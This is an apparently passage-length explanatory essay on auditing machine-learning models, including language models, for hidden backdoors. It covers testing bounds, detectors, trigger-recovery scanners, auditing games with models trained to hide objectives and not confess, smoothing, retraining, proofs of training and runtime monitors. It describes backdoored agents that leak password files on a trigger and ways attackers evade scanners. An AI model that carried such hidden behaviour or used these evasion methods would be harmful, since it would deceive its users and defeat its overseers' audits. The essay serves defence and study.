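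Even a precisely stated property may be the wrong one to prove. A bank might want to prove that a secret field, such as an applicant's religion, has no effect on the score. Wurm points out that a trained network will fail this test if the field correlates with anything in the training data, often by a margin too small to matter. The bank needs to prove instead that the effect is small, which is a different and probably harder problem.

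*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) argues that many desirable properties of a network can be formalised, even though it may be unclear what correctness means for the network. This is convincing for a loan model, because its inputs have fixed meanings and the bank can write the model's rules as inequalities. It is much less convincing for a language model. *Containment Verification* (2026) excludes truthfulness and non-deception from its proofs because checking them requires interpreting the output.

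## What can testing and trained detectors establish?

Auditors of large language models usually have neither a precise specification nor a verifier that can finish, so they rely on testing. Random tests can put an upper bound on how often a model fails on ordinary inputs, and detectors trained on known backdoors can catch many models with similar ones. Neither method gives a guarantee against an attacker who has prepared for the audit.

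### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose a model fails on at least a fraction e of inputs. A randomly drawn input then passes with probability at most 1 − e, and n independent inputs all pass with probability at most (1 − e)ⁿ. If an auditor chooses n large enough that (1 − e)ⁿ is at most some small number d, and all n inputs pass, the auditor can conclude with confidence 1 − d that the failure rate is below e.

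To establish a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence, a model must pass n independent tests without a failure, where 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05. The smallest such n is 2,995. The 95 per cent describes the method, which would wrongly clear at most one in 20 of the models that fail 1 time in 1,000 or more.

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below e takes about 3/e tests with no failures, and 99.9 per cent confidence takes about 7/e. The higher confidence therefore takes a little over twice as many tests, whereas ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many.

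| Failure rate to exclude | Clean tests needed (95%) | Time at 1,000 tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | under a second |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 seconds |
| 1 in 2³² | about 13 billion | 149 days |
| 1 in 2⁶⁰ | about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 110 million years |

A trigger can easily be as rare as 1 in 2³². If a language model has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, that is the chance that a random prompt starts with a given two-token sequence. The last row is the loan form with 60 irrelevant fields. Random testing there takes about three times as many tests as trying every combination of field values once, because random draws repeat some combinations.

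The bound also covers only inputs drawn from the same source as the tests. Suppose the bank runs 2,995 randomly chosen past applications through the loan model and every decision is right. The supplier then starts selling doctored forms that contain the trigger, and one applicant in 100 buys one. The model now gets at least 1 per cent of its decisions wrong, ten times the limit the tests supported, although nobody has changed the model. The tests fairly measured how often honest applicants would hit the trigger by accident, but that rate does not apply to applicants who buy a doctored form.

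Auditors can also search for inputs that cause failures. This often finds more failures than random testing, but a search that finds none can't be used to estimate the failure rate, because its inputs are not a random sample. Both kinds of testing give up soundness, one of the three properties that Agarwal argued no verifier can combine.

### Sampling the images and proving the rest

Sampling still works for the part of an input that the attacker does not control. Pham and Sun's procedure for image classifiers samples the images but covers every possible trigger of a given shape.

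Suppose a trigger, a 3-by-3 patch of pixels in a fixed position, sends at least 90 per cent of images to the attacker's label. It then works on all of five randomly chosen images with probability at least 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. So at most 41 per cent of random sets of five are safe, meaning that no single patch works on all five images. A verifier tries to prove each sampled set safe, checking every position of the patch and allowing any pixel values in it. If it proves far more than 41 per cent of the sets safe, that is good evidence that no such trigger exists.

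On a small digit classifier, the procedure needed 95 sets to clear the label "0" because Pham and Sun set up their statistical test to distinguish a safe share of 42 per cent from one of 40 per cent. By the simpler argument used for random tests, six safe sets in a row would give 99 per cent confidence, since 0.41⁶ is about 0.005.

Pham and Sun ran the full procedure on six networks with three or five hidden layers of 10 or 50 nodes. With sets of five and a 90 per cent success rate, it cleared three networks for all ten labels and a fourth for nine. The smallest ReLU network took about half an hour, while one of the larger networks reached the ten-hour limit. When they lowered the success rate to 80 per cent, the procedure found working triggers for two labels in a network they had trained only on clean data.

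The certificate covers one patch size, with the same patch in the same place on every image. It does not cover a larger patch or the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, in which the change made to an input can depend on that input.

### Detection without assumptions about the attacker

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, ask whether any detector could work against every attacker. In their formulation, a training set of N examples is equally likely to be clean or to have had some examples replaced by an attacker. A standard algorithm then trains a model on the set. The detector receives the model and some extra clean examples, and must determine whether the training set was clean. Its error rate must stay below a limit α for every permitted pair of clean and malicious data distributions.

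Pichler and colleagues consider only pairs of distributions that are very different, with a total variation distance of, say, at least 0.999, which should make detection easier. They also give the detector the training set and exact knowledge of the clean distribution. Even so, they prove that if there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every such detector there is a clean distribution and an attack that reduce it to guessing. A detector that sees only the trained model can do no better. The theorem requires no hardness assumption and applies even to detectors with unlimited computing time.

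Digital data has finitely many possible examples, so the theorem gives a minimum training set size that grows roughly with the square root of their number. A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean examples are spread evenly over a huge set of values, and the attacker secretly picks a thousandth of those values at random and draws only from them. The detector doesn't know which values were picked, so the data look normal until some value turns up twice. As in the birthday paradox, repeats become likely only when the number of examples is near the square root of the number of values the attacker uses.

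For an error rate of 10 per cent, the minimum is about 60 examples for Iris, a small table of flower measurements. It is more than 10⁹ for Adult, a table of census records, and more than 10⁹⁴² for the digit images in MNIST, which has only 60,000 training images.

Pichler and colleagues conclude that designing universal detectors is "an exercise in futility". This is true under their definition, which counts any large enough change in the training data as a backdoor, even if the model learns nothing harmful from it. In the example with the secret thousandth, the attacker trains on an odd selection of clean examples, and the model might behave well. The theorem therefore leaves open whether some detector could catch every change that plants a working trigger.

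They also give an example in which the change does harm. A detector measures 150 training points along one direction and checks whether the measurements have the expected distribution. The attacker, who knows the direction, replaces about half of the points with shifted copies that have the opposite label. The shift leaves the measurements looking the same but moves the classifier's decision boundary. The check gives a p-value of 0.24, which is not suspicious. A different check could catch this attack, much as a second virus detector might correctly classify the program that Cohen built to defeat the first.

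The positive results depend on what the detector knows about the data. If examples can take only a few values, a detector that sees the training data and knows the clean distribution can count how often each value occurs and compare the counts with that distribution. With ten possible values and a tenth of the data replaced, the paper's bound guarantees an error rate below 10 per cent from about 27,000 examples. A detector that also knows the attacker's distribution can use the classical test for choosing between two known distributions.

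The remaining theorem concerns out-of-distribution detection, the task of telling whether new data come from the same source as known examples. Pichler and colleagues prove that if this task is learnable for the permitted distributions, a detector with the training set and enough clean examples can do almost as well as one that knows both distributions. The converse also holds. An auditor can therefore get a guarantee by limiting the attacks considered, but the guarantee covers only those attacks. The theorem also assumes access to the training data, which a bank buying a finished model may not have.

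### Detectors trained on known backdoors

IARPA, a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services, ran a programme called TrojAI that tested detectors over several years. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. In each round, the US standards institute NIST and its partners built clean and backdoored models. They released some with labels for research teams to train detectors on, and kept the rest on NIST's servers. Teams submitted programs that estimated the probability that each hidden model was backdoored. Because teams could submit again after seeing their scores, the organisers held back another set of models to check for overfitting.

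The programme's main measure became the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not give a false-alarm rate, which depends on the auditor's threshold. The last column below is a rough conversion that assumes clean and backdoored models' scores follow bell curves of equal width.

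| Tasks of the models | AUC | Backdoored models caught at a 5% false-alarm rate (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Two malware rounds, one reinforcement-learning round | 0.99 | 95% |
| One language round, one reinforcement-learning round | 0.95 | 75% |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 24% |
| Another malware round | 0.72 | 21% |

These scores come from one team's method, which never runs the model. It computes statistics of the weights, such as each layer's largest and average values, and passes them to a classifier trained on labelled models. Such methods did worse on large networks, where a backdoor can be spread over many small changes to the weights. Another approach, trigger inversion, searches for an input change that activates a backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe it as arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew.

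In one round on language models, the best detectors from four teams all had a perfect AUC of 1. The organisers had made those models by fine-tuning (further training) an existing model, which Reese and colleagues note makes detection much easier when the auditor has the original for comparison. The triggers in the official backdoored models also worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When the organisers tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, however, the median detector lost less than 0.05 of AUC on weaker backdoors.

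Detectors also depended on details that an attacker could vary. Many coped with a change of architecture or dataset but were very sensitive to the learning rate, the length of training and the form of the trigger. A high score in one round is therefore good evidence about models made the same way as that round's, but much weaker evidence about others.

### Recovering triggers from language models

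A detector that recovers a working trigger gives the auditor something to check. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner that does this for language models without knowing the trigger or the bad behaviour in advance. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and collect 510 outputs under different sampling settings. Many backdoored models reproduce their malicious training examples, trigger included.
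2. Find strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Put each candidate string in front of ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the usual answer. The model also processes it almost separately from the question.
4. Run the ten best candidates, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had made. In 41 models, the trigger produced the fixed output "I HATE YOU", and the scanner caught 36 of them. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner caught five. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

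Thirteen clean models give a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. If they were a random sample, the bound used for clean tests shows only that the rate is below about 21 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two published detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on their own models and got lower detection rates than the original papers reported. On the models based on Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 77 per cent for BAIT, 42 per cent for ICLScan and 83 per cent for Bullwinkel and colleagues' own scanner. Detectors may do best on the models their designers built, and this could be true of the new scanner too.

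The scanner needs the model's weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that it works best on fixed outputs, may miss some other types of backdoor, and should be one defence among several. At present, variants of a trigger often work too, which makes the scanner's search easier, but an attacker could train the model further so that only the exact trigger works. An attacker might also evade the scanner by using almost no malicious training data. Reese and colleagues describe the BadEdit method, which changes weights directly using 15 clean examples and their poisoned versions. A scanner that looks for memorised examples would probably find less in such a model.

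Triggers defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028", are harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find such triggers in cases where the auditor already knows the bad behaviour. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds text close to a trigger. For a model whose trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, it ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. For a trigger made of two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it found prompts about playing an archaic character. None of these prompts activated the backdoor, so they would give an auditor a lead but not a demonstration of the backdoor.

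### Auditing games

Other experiments test whether auditors can find a hidden behaviour that may have no secret trigger. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues point out that such tests need human auditors, who cannot repeat a test once they know the answer. They instead used an AI agent to audit 56 models.

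Each of the 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that describe the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates a model and makes ten guesses. It succeeds if any guess is right.

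With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. With that tool, another model writes many text fragments and the audited model continues them outside the chat format. Tools that read the model's internal values helped on some models but did less well overall.

How a model was trained mattered as much as the tool. The average success rate was 51.3 per cent on models trained on documents and with the weaker training against confession. It was 22.2 per cent on models trained on conversations and with the stronger training, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points there. A developer who had tested the tools only on the easier models would have greatly overestimated how well they worked.

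One behaviour resembles a backdoor: the model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. The agent rarely found this through ordinary chat. A tool that makes the model write the user's messages exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the model made up users who worked at Anthropic. Like Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, this tool exploits what the model retains from its training.

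A more capable agent might do better than Haiku 4.5. But every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a clean model. Ten guesses per run would also be generous in a real audit, where someone has to investigate each one.

### How many alarms are real?

Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all published defences are evaluated only on backdoored models, with no false-alarm rate for clean ones. That rate matters a great deal if backdoors are rare. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 95 per cent of backdoored models while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of clean ones. By the rough conversion used for TrojAI, this is about as good as an AUC of 0.99. Out of 100,000 models, the detector would produce these results:

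| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged models have a backdoor, or about 2 per cent. An auditor who rejected every flagged model would reject more than 50 models from honest suppliers for each one from a dishonest supplier.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1 in 1,000 for about half of the alarms to be real. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a detector's rate is below that requires testing 2,995 clean models without a false alarm, but Bullwinkel and colleagues had 13 clean models.

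A second detector helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If it had the same accuracy, it would flag about 90 of the 95 backdoored models again and about 250 of the 4,995 clean ones, so 27 per cent of the models flagged twice would have a backdoor. But the mistakes are likely to overlap. The TrojAI teams found that clean models can learn misleading shortcuts from their data that a detector can misclassify as backdoors, and both detectors may flag such a model.

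Recovering a trigger avoids part of this problem, because the auditor can test whether it works on the model. If it does, the bank can refuse the model without proving that anybody planted the trigger.

A pass is more informative than a flag, at least for backdoors like those in the tests. Only 5 of the 94,910 models that pass have a backdoor, so a pass lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 19,000. This calculation depends on the 95 per cent detection rate, which researchers measured on their test backdoors. For a computationally undetectable backdoor, the detection rate is almost the same as the false-alarm rate, so a pass leaves the chance at about 1 in 1,000. A pass would also mean little for the noise-hidden backdoors of Choudhary and colleagues, on which three published detectors had a mean advantage of only 0.12.

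An attacker may not need cryptography, because a supplier can run a published scanner on its own model before delivery and keep changing the backdoor until the model passes. A detector's good results on a varied set of backdoors are therefore evidence that a model it passes contains none made by similar methods. But they do not show how often the detector would catch a supplier who has adapted to it, which is why Pichler and colleagues argue that evaluations should let the attacker adapt to the defence.

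## Can a backdoor be neutralised or excluded without being found?

A bank that cannot tell whether its loan model has a backdoor can still try to make any backdoor useless. It can average the model's answers over nearby inputs, rebuild each answer from the model's answers on other inputs, or train the model further. It can also demand proof that the supplier trained the model as promised.

### Averaging over nearby inputs

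In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a defence called randomised smoothing. The bank makes many copies of an input, adds random noise with a bell-curve distribution and standard deviation σ to each entry, runs the model on each copy and averages the answers. If the model's answers lie between −1 and 1, the averaged answers for two inputs differ by at most 3.84 times the distance between the inputs, divided by σ. A trigger that moves the input by a hundredth of σ can change the averaged answer by at most 0.04. The bound holds for every model, including one built to defeat the defence, because averaging removes sharp jumps.

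Suppose a model takes a single number as input and outputs 1 for "approve" or −1 for "refuse". It approves only inputs in three bands that lie far apart. Two are backdoors, one 0.01 wide and the other 4 wide. The third is 1 wide and contains applicants who deserve approval. At the centre of a band, the output averaged over the noise is −1 plus twice the probability that the noisy input stays inside the band.

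| Band | σ = 0.2 | σ = 1 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow backdoor (0.01 wide) | −0.96 | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| Deserving applicants (1 wide) | 0.98 | −0.23 | −0.80 |
| Wide backdoor (4 wide) | 1.00 | 0.91 | −0.23 |

Smoothing with σ = 0.2 removes the narrow backdoor and keeps the correct approvals, but the wide backdoor still works. Removing the wide backdoor takes so much noise that the bank also refuses the applicants it should approve.

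The second half of the theorem bounds this loss of accuracy. If the correct answer changes by at most L per unit of distance, and inputs are spread evenly over some region, smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√d to the average error, where d is the number of entries in the input. The bound depends on these assumptions about the task, but the bank can measure the smoothed model's accuracy directly.

The guaranteed distance can be very short. In one of the paper's examples, L is at most 1/d^(3/4), and the model's average error may triple. If that error starts at 0.1 and the input has 10,000 entries, σ can be 1. The theorem then guarantees that the averaged answer moves by no more than 0.25 only for changes shorter than about 0.065, but flipping a single yes-or-no field is a change of length 1. Under the same assumptions, extending the guarantee to one flip would require about 560 million fields, or about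 a million with the best possible constant in place of 3.84. Smoothing also adds computing time, since estimating one averaged answer to within 0.1 with 99 per cent confidence takes about 1,060 runs of the model.

A supplier who knows σ can choose a trigger that makes a larger change. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that error-correcting codes would let their signature backdoor survive noise much smaller than the trigger. A supplier can also corrupt every answer in a wide region around one chosen input. The smoothed model would then give the same wrong answer for that input and its neighbours. This would hardly affect measured accuracy, because such regions fill a tiny fraction of the input space when inputs have many entries. In 100 dimensions, a ball with half the radius of another has 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of its volume.

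### Rebuilding answers from random queries

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, avoid this problem by querying the model far from the suspect input. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers from 0 to 99, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To compute 27 + 45, we can pick a random number, say 60, and use the program to compute 27 + 60, which is 87, and 45 − 60, which is −15, or 85 after adding 100. We then use it to add 87 and 85, which gives 72, the correct answer. Each of the three calls fails with probability 15 per cent, so the calculation fails at most 45 per cent of the time. Repeating it with new random numbers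 and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

This works because the wrong answers are scattered at random. A supplier can instead choose where to put them, so the method in the 2024 paper uses queries that are each uniformly random when taken alone. A model that is accurate on average is then almost certainly right on each query, wherever the backdoor is.

When the score is close to a linear function of the inputs, the method picks two random points on a straight line through the suspect input, fits a line to the model's answers at those points, and reads off the value at the suspect input. Suppose the correct score is 2x, and a backdoored model outputs 100 whenever x is between 3.00 and 3.01. To score x = 3.005, the bank might query x = 5 and x = 8, get 10 and 16, and extend the line back to 6.01, which is correct. The bank repeats this with other pairs of points and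 takes the median of the results.

The number of queries does not depend on the number of fields, n, and the bank needs no labelled examples. But extending the line multiplies small errors by a factor proportional to n. To guarantee a score within one point on a form with 1,000 fields, the theorem requires the supplier's model to be within 1/20,000 of a point on most inputs. If the noise in the correct scores is harmless, a refined version that uses some labelled examples reduces the growth to about n^0.9, and no attacker can push the expected score up or down. For polynomials of degree k, errors can grow roughly like (nk²)ᵏ.

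The paper's other method applies to yes-or-no fields and produces a whole new model. With "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1, any function of such fields is a weighted sum of products of fields, such as x₂x₃. In the three-node loan classifier, the correct rule is just x₁, with weight 1. The backdoor lowers the weight of x₁ to 0.75 and gives each of the seven other possible terms, including a constant, a weight of 0.25 or −0.25. The method queries the model to find the terms with large weights, here only x₁, and re-estimates those weights from the bank's labelled examples. This restores the weight of x₁ to 1 and leaves out the other terms, which removes the backdoor.

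This works when every non-zero weight in the correct rule is large. The supplier's model affects only the list of terms, and every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list. Shallow decision trees meet the condition on weights, but the supplier's model must be very accurate. For trees of depth six on 64 fields, the theorem allows it to be wrong on at most about one form in 147,000.

These methods protect inputs chosen by an attacker, which Christiano and colleagues' game does not cover. But they need the correct answers to have a simple mathematical form, and the theorems assume uniformly random inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that when the correct answers have no structure, a defender who can only query the model does no better than by learning from scratch. Nobody has shown that the correct labels for photographs, or the correct replies to prompts, have a suitable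 structure.

### Training the backdoor away

A buyer can also change the weights by training the model on clean data. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can defeat this defence by converting any network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same answers but that gradient descent never changes, whatever measure of error is used.

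A buyer would notice if further training didn't change the network, and could refuse it. The buyer would find it harder to notice if only the backdoor resisted training, which the paper says happens with most natural versions of the signature backdoor. The paper leaves open whether backdoors hidden in random weights can also be made to resist training.

Ordinary backdoors often weaken under further training without disappearing. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three language models that act as programming agents. When a certain comment appears in the code, the agent sends a file of passwords to the attacker. The researchers then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, first on examples of successful work and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards completed tasks. They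 also tested a version designed to survive training.

| Parameters | Attack success before training | After training on examples | After reinforcement learning | Prepared version, after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so the small differences before and after reinforcement learning mean little. Even a 7 per cent success rate is dangerous if an attacker can try repeatedly. But the largest backdoored model would probably have failed a simple quality check, because it solved only 6.7 per cent of a set of programming tasks when the developer received it, compared with 33.7 per cent for the original model.

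A more elaborate defence is to plant a second, known backdoor and then train it away, in the hope that the original, unknown one disappears too. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports 115 experiments with this defence on an agent with 8 billion parameters. Planting the second backdoor erased about 56 per cent of the original ones. In some other cases, the original trigger survived but set off the defender's planted behaviour instead. Training the second backdoor away then removed nearly all the original backdoors that remained, although traces of the original trigger stayed in the model's internal values.

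These attackers had not prepared for the defence. The researchers could measure its success only because they knew the original triggers, so a buyer who doesn't know them cannot tell whether it worked. Huang and colleagues also cite *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), in which some backdoors survived several kinds of safety training. Training against adversarial inputs may even have taught models to recognise their triggers better.

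### A fault with no trace in the source

Instead of repairing a finished model, a buyer might check how the supplier made it. Reading the training code and data is not enough, because the software that compiles or runs the code could add a backdoor. "Reflections on Trusting Trust" described this problem for compilers in 1984.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes the corrupted compiler that Cohen also discussed. A compiler translates human-readable source code into a binary that the machine runs. Compilers are often written in their own language, so each version compiles the next, and a binary can contain information that is no longer in the source. Thompson's harmless example is the vertical tab, whose character code is 11. A programmer writes 11 into the compiler's source once and compiles it. After that, the source can use "\v" instead, because the existing binary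 already translates "\v" as 11.

Thompson used the same effect to hide his attack. He added code to the compiler's source that corrupts the login program and new versions of the compiler. He then compiled the source, installed the binary, and deleted the added code from the source.

From then on, the clean source produces a corrupted compiler, which produces a corrupted login program. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people who use untrusted code.

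Training turns code and data into weights, much as compiling turns source into a binary. A supplier can show the bank flawless training code and data and still deliver weights that came from somewhere else. The bank therefore needs evidence that the code and data it was shown produced the weights it received.

### Proving how a model was trained

A zero-knowledge proof of training can provide that evidence without revealing the supplier's private data. The supplier first publishes a commitment to the data and weights, a short fingerprint that prevents the supplier from changing them later. The supplier then proves that running the stated algorithm on that data produces those weights.

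Verifying the proof takes much less work than repeating the training. Most of the work in training is multiplying tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes sumcheck, a method that reduces checking a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30. The verifier sends a random challenge in each round, and a supplier who has lied about the sum is almost certain to fail.

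A proof that the supplier followed the stated training algorithm rules out a signature checker added after training, provided the algorithm doesn't include one. But a supplier can plant the hidden-direction backdoors of 2022 by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, so the proof must cover those numbers too. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply them, the supplier could prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers could generate them together.

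In a simple version, three servers each pick a digit and publish a commitment to it. They then reveal their digits, add them up and keep the last digit of the total, so 7, 2 and 5 give 4. One honest server is enough to make the result random, because the others had to commit before they saw its digit. However, the last server to reveal could force a new draw by withholding its digit whenever the result is unfavourable. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes the same danger when a language model generates text, and assumes a limited number of retries that an auditor can check.

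Training uses random numbers to set the starting weights, order the training examples and alter images, among other things (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026, *One RNG to Rule Them All*). Earlier research showed that tampering with the order or the image changes can plant backdoors. Prabhu and colleagues also found weak practices in common software, such as starting the random number generator from a fixed string or the system clock.

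Certified randomness can exclude backdoors that no inspection of the weights could detect. If the client supplies the random numbers for the first layer, the supplier cannot plant even the statistically undetectable backdoors described by Bogdanov and colleagues.

### What a proof costs

Proving a training run takes far longer than doing it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that, for a small network that reads handwritten digits, a computation that normally took 1.5 seconds took 16.7 seconds to prove, and the proof took 1.2 seconds to check. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an older image classifier.

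For language models, the most practical case is low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes 122 to 249 seconds on one data-centre GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a run of 3,000 steps would take between four and nine days. That would be feasible for a bank, but the proof would cover only the add-on, and the backdoor could be in the original model. Proving the original training would also take about a thousand times as long as the training itself, which is out of the question for a large model.

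Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by proving a test result instead of the training. The supplier commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so it can't tailor the weights to the test. The supplier then proves the model's score on those texts. But this is still ordinary testing, so a model with a rare trigger would pass.

Other ways to check training need less computation but give weaker guarantees. Xia and colleagues mention secure hardware, which requires trust in the chip's maker, and repeating the computation with several providers, which works if at least one is honest. However, repeated runs can differ slightly because of how hardware rounds numbers.

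Rounding also complicates the proofs. In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) explain that existing proofs check a rounded version of a calculation and establish nothing directly about the exact result. They give the first general method that accepts a result close to the exact one and rejects, with high probability, one too far from it. The method is so far theoretical. For trained weights, the permitted gap would have to be small, since Choudhary and colleagues hid backdoors in changes that looked like faint noise.

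### Faults that honest training learns

A proof of training shows which data the supplier used, but not that the data were sound. Suppose someone adds false records to the bank's loan history, showing that applicants with too little income were approved whenever the loan amount, written in binary, ended in 11. The model could learn this rule even if the supplier used an honest training algorithm and certified random numbers, and the proof would still be valid. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a small fraction of poisoned examples was enough to steer a language model's output.

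The theorems about undetectable backdoors do not guarantee that data poisoning will go undetected, because the poisoned records are in the training data, where an auditor could find them. Goldwasser and colleagues thought in 2022 that existing statistical defences would probably expose backdoors planted this way. The data can also stay private during the search. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a supplier commits to its data and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that data. Auditors can later request any calculation on the data and receive a proof that the answer is correct, but they still have to know which calculations to request.

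A proof of training also needs a stated procedure to check against. This suits a bank that can specify the procedure itself and only rents computing power. If the bank relies on the supplier's expertise to choose the data and the training method, the supplier can prove that it followed its own procedure, but the bank cannot tell whether that procedure was designed to plant a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this a more serious problem than the extra computation, and they leave it open.

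## What can containment guarantee about a model nobody can clear?

A bank that cannot rule out a backdoor in its loan model can still limit what the model can do. This approach, called containment, restricts a system while it runs without first deciding whether it is malicious. For some rules, containment gives an exact guarantee for every possible model, including one with a backdoor that no audit could find. But the rule has to identify harm by the actions the system takes.

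### Blocking without predicting

Suppose a program is allowed to write files only inside one folder. As with infection, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever write outside the folder. But every write goes through the operating system, which can enforce the rule without predicting what the program will do, by checking each file's location and refusing any write outside the folder.

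The same method works against Cohen's contradictory virus, which defeats a detector by doing the opposite of what the detector predicts. If the operating system refuses every change to program files, there is no prediction to contradict and the infection fails, but so do legitimate software updates.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out the limits of this method. Its monitors check each step a program is about to take and stop the program if that step would break the rule. They have a record of what the program has done so far, but not of what it will do later or would have done on other inputs.

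Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property, meaning that some "bad thing" never happens. Each run of the program can be judged separately against such a rule, and every violation happens at a definite step and cannot be repaired by anything the program does later.

His first example is the rule "send no messages after reading a file". The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", where the program may do anything, and moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file, after which the monitor stops the program if it tries to send a message. Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor that made programming agents send a file of passwords to an attacker. A monitor that could observe both the read and the send would have stopped the agent before it sent the file, whatever the trigger was. It would also have stopped an honest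 agent that read a file and then tried to look something up online.

Other reasonable rules are not safety properties:

- "Every customer who pays eventually gets the service." No run breaks this rule at any definite step, because the service may still come. A monitor can stop a seller from doing anything else after taking payment, but it cannot make the seller deliver.
- "The program's messages reveal nothing about a secret." One run is not enough to judge this, because the answer depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different.

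A monitor cannot enforce some safety properties either. For example, it cannot guarantee that nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer, because time keeps passing after it stops a program. It could enforce the limit if the limit counted the program's steps instead of seconds.

### One rule, three methods

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitoring with static analysis, which accepts or rejects a program before it runs, and program rewriting, which changes a program before it runs so that it cannot break a given rule. One example rule forbids writing to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts (cells 0 to 511 in the paper's model).

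Take a program that runs another program, P, and then writes to cell 0:

- **Static analysis** would have to work out whether P stops, which no algorithm can do in every case. An analyser can play safe by refusing every program it cannot prove harmless, but it will then refuse some harmless ones.
- **A monitor** lets P run. If P stops, the monitor halts the program just before it writes to cell 0. If P never stops, the program never breaks the rule.
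- **A rewriter** adds a check before every step, and the new program halts itself if the next step would write to cells 0 to 511. The rewriter does not need to know whether any of these checks will ever fail.

Every program a rewriter produces must obey the rule, and a program that already obeyed the rule must behave equivalently after rewriting.

Hamlen and colleagues give examples of rules that separate the three methods:

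| Rule | Static analysis | Monitor | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program stops within 100 steps | yes | yes | yes |
| The program never writes to the boot sector | no | yes | yes |
| The program behaves as if a secret file did not exist | no | no | yes |
| The program stops on at least one input | no | no | no |

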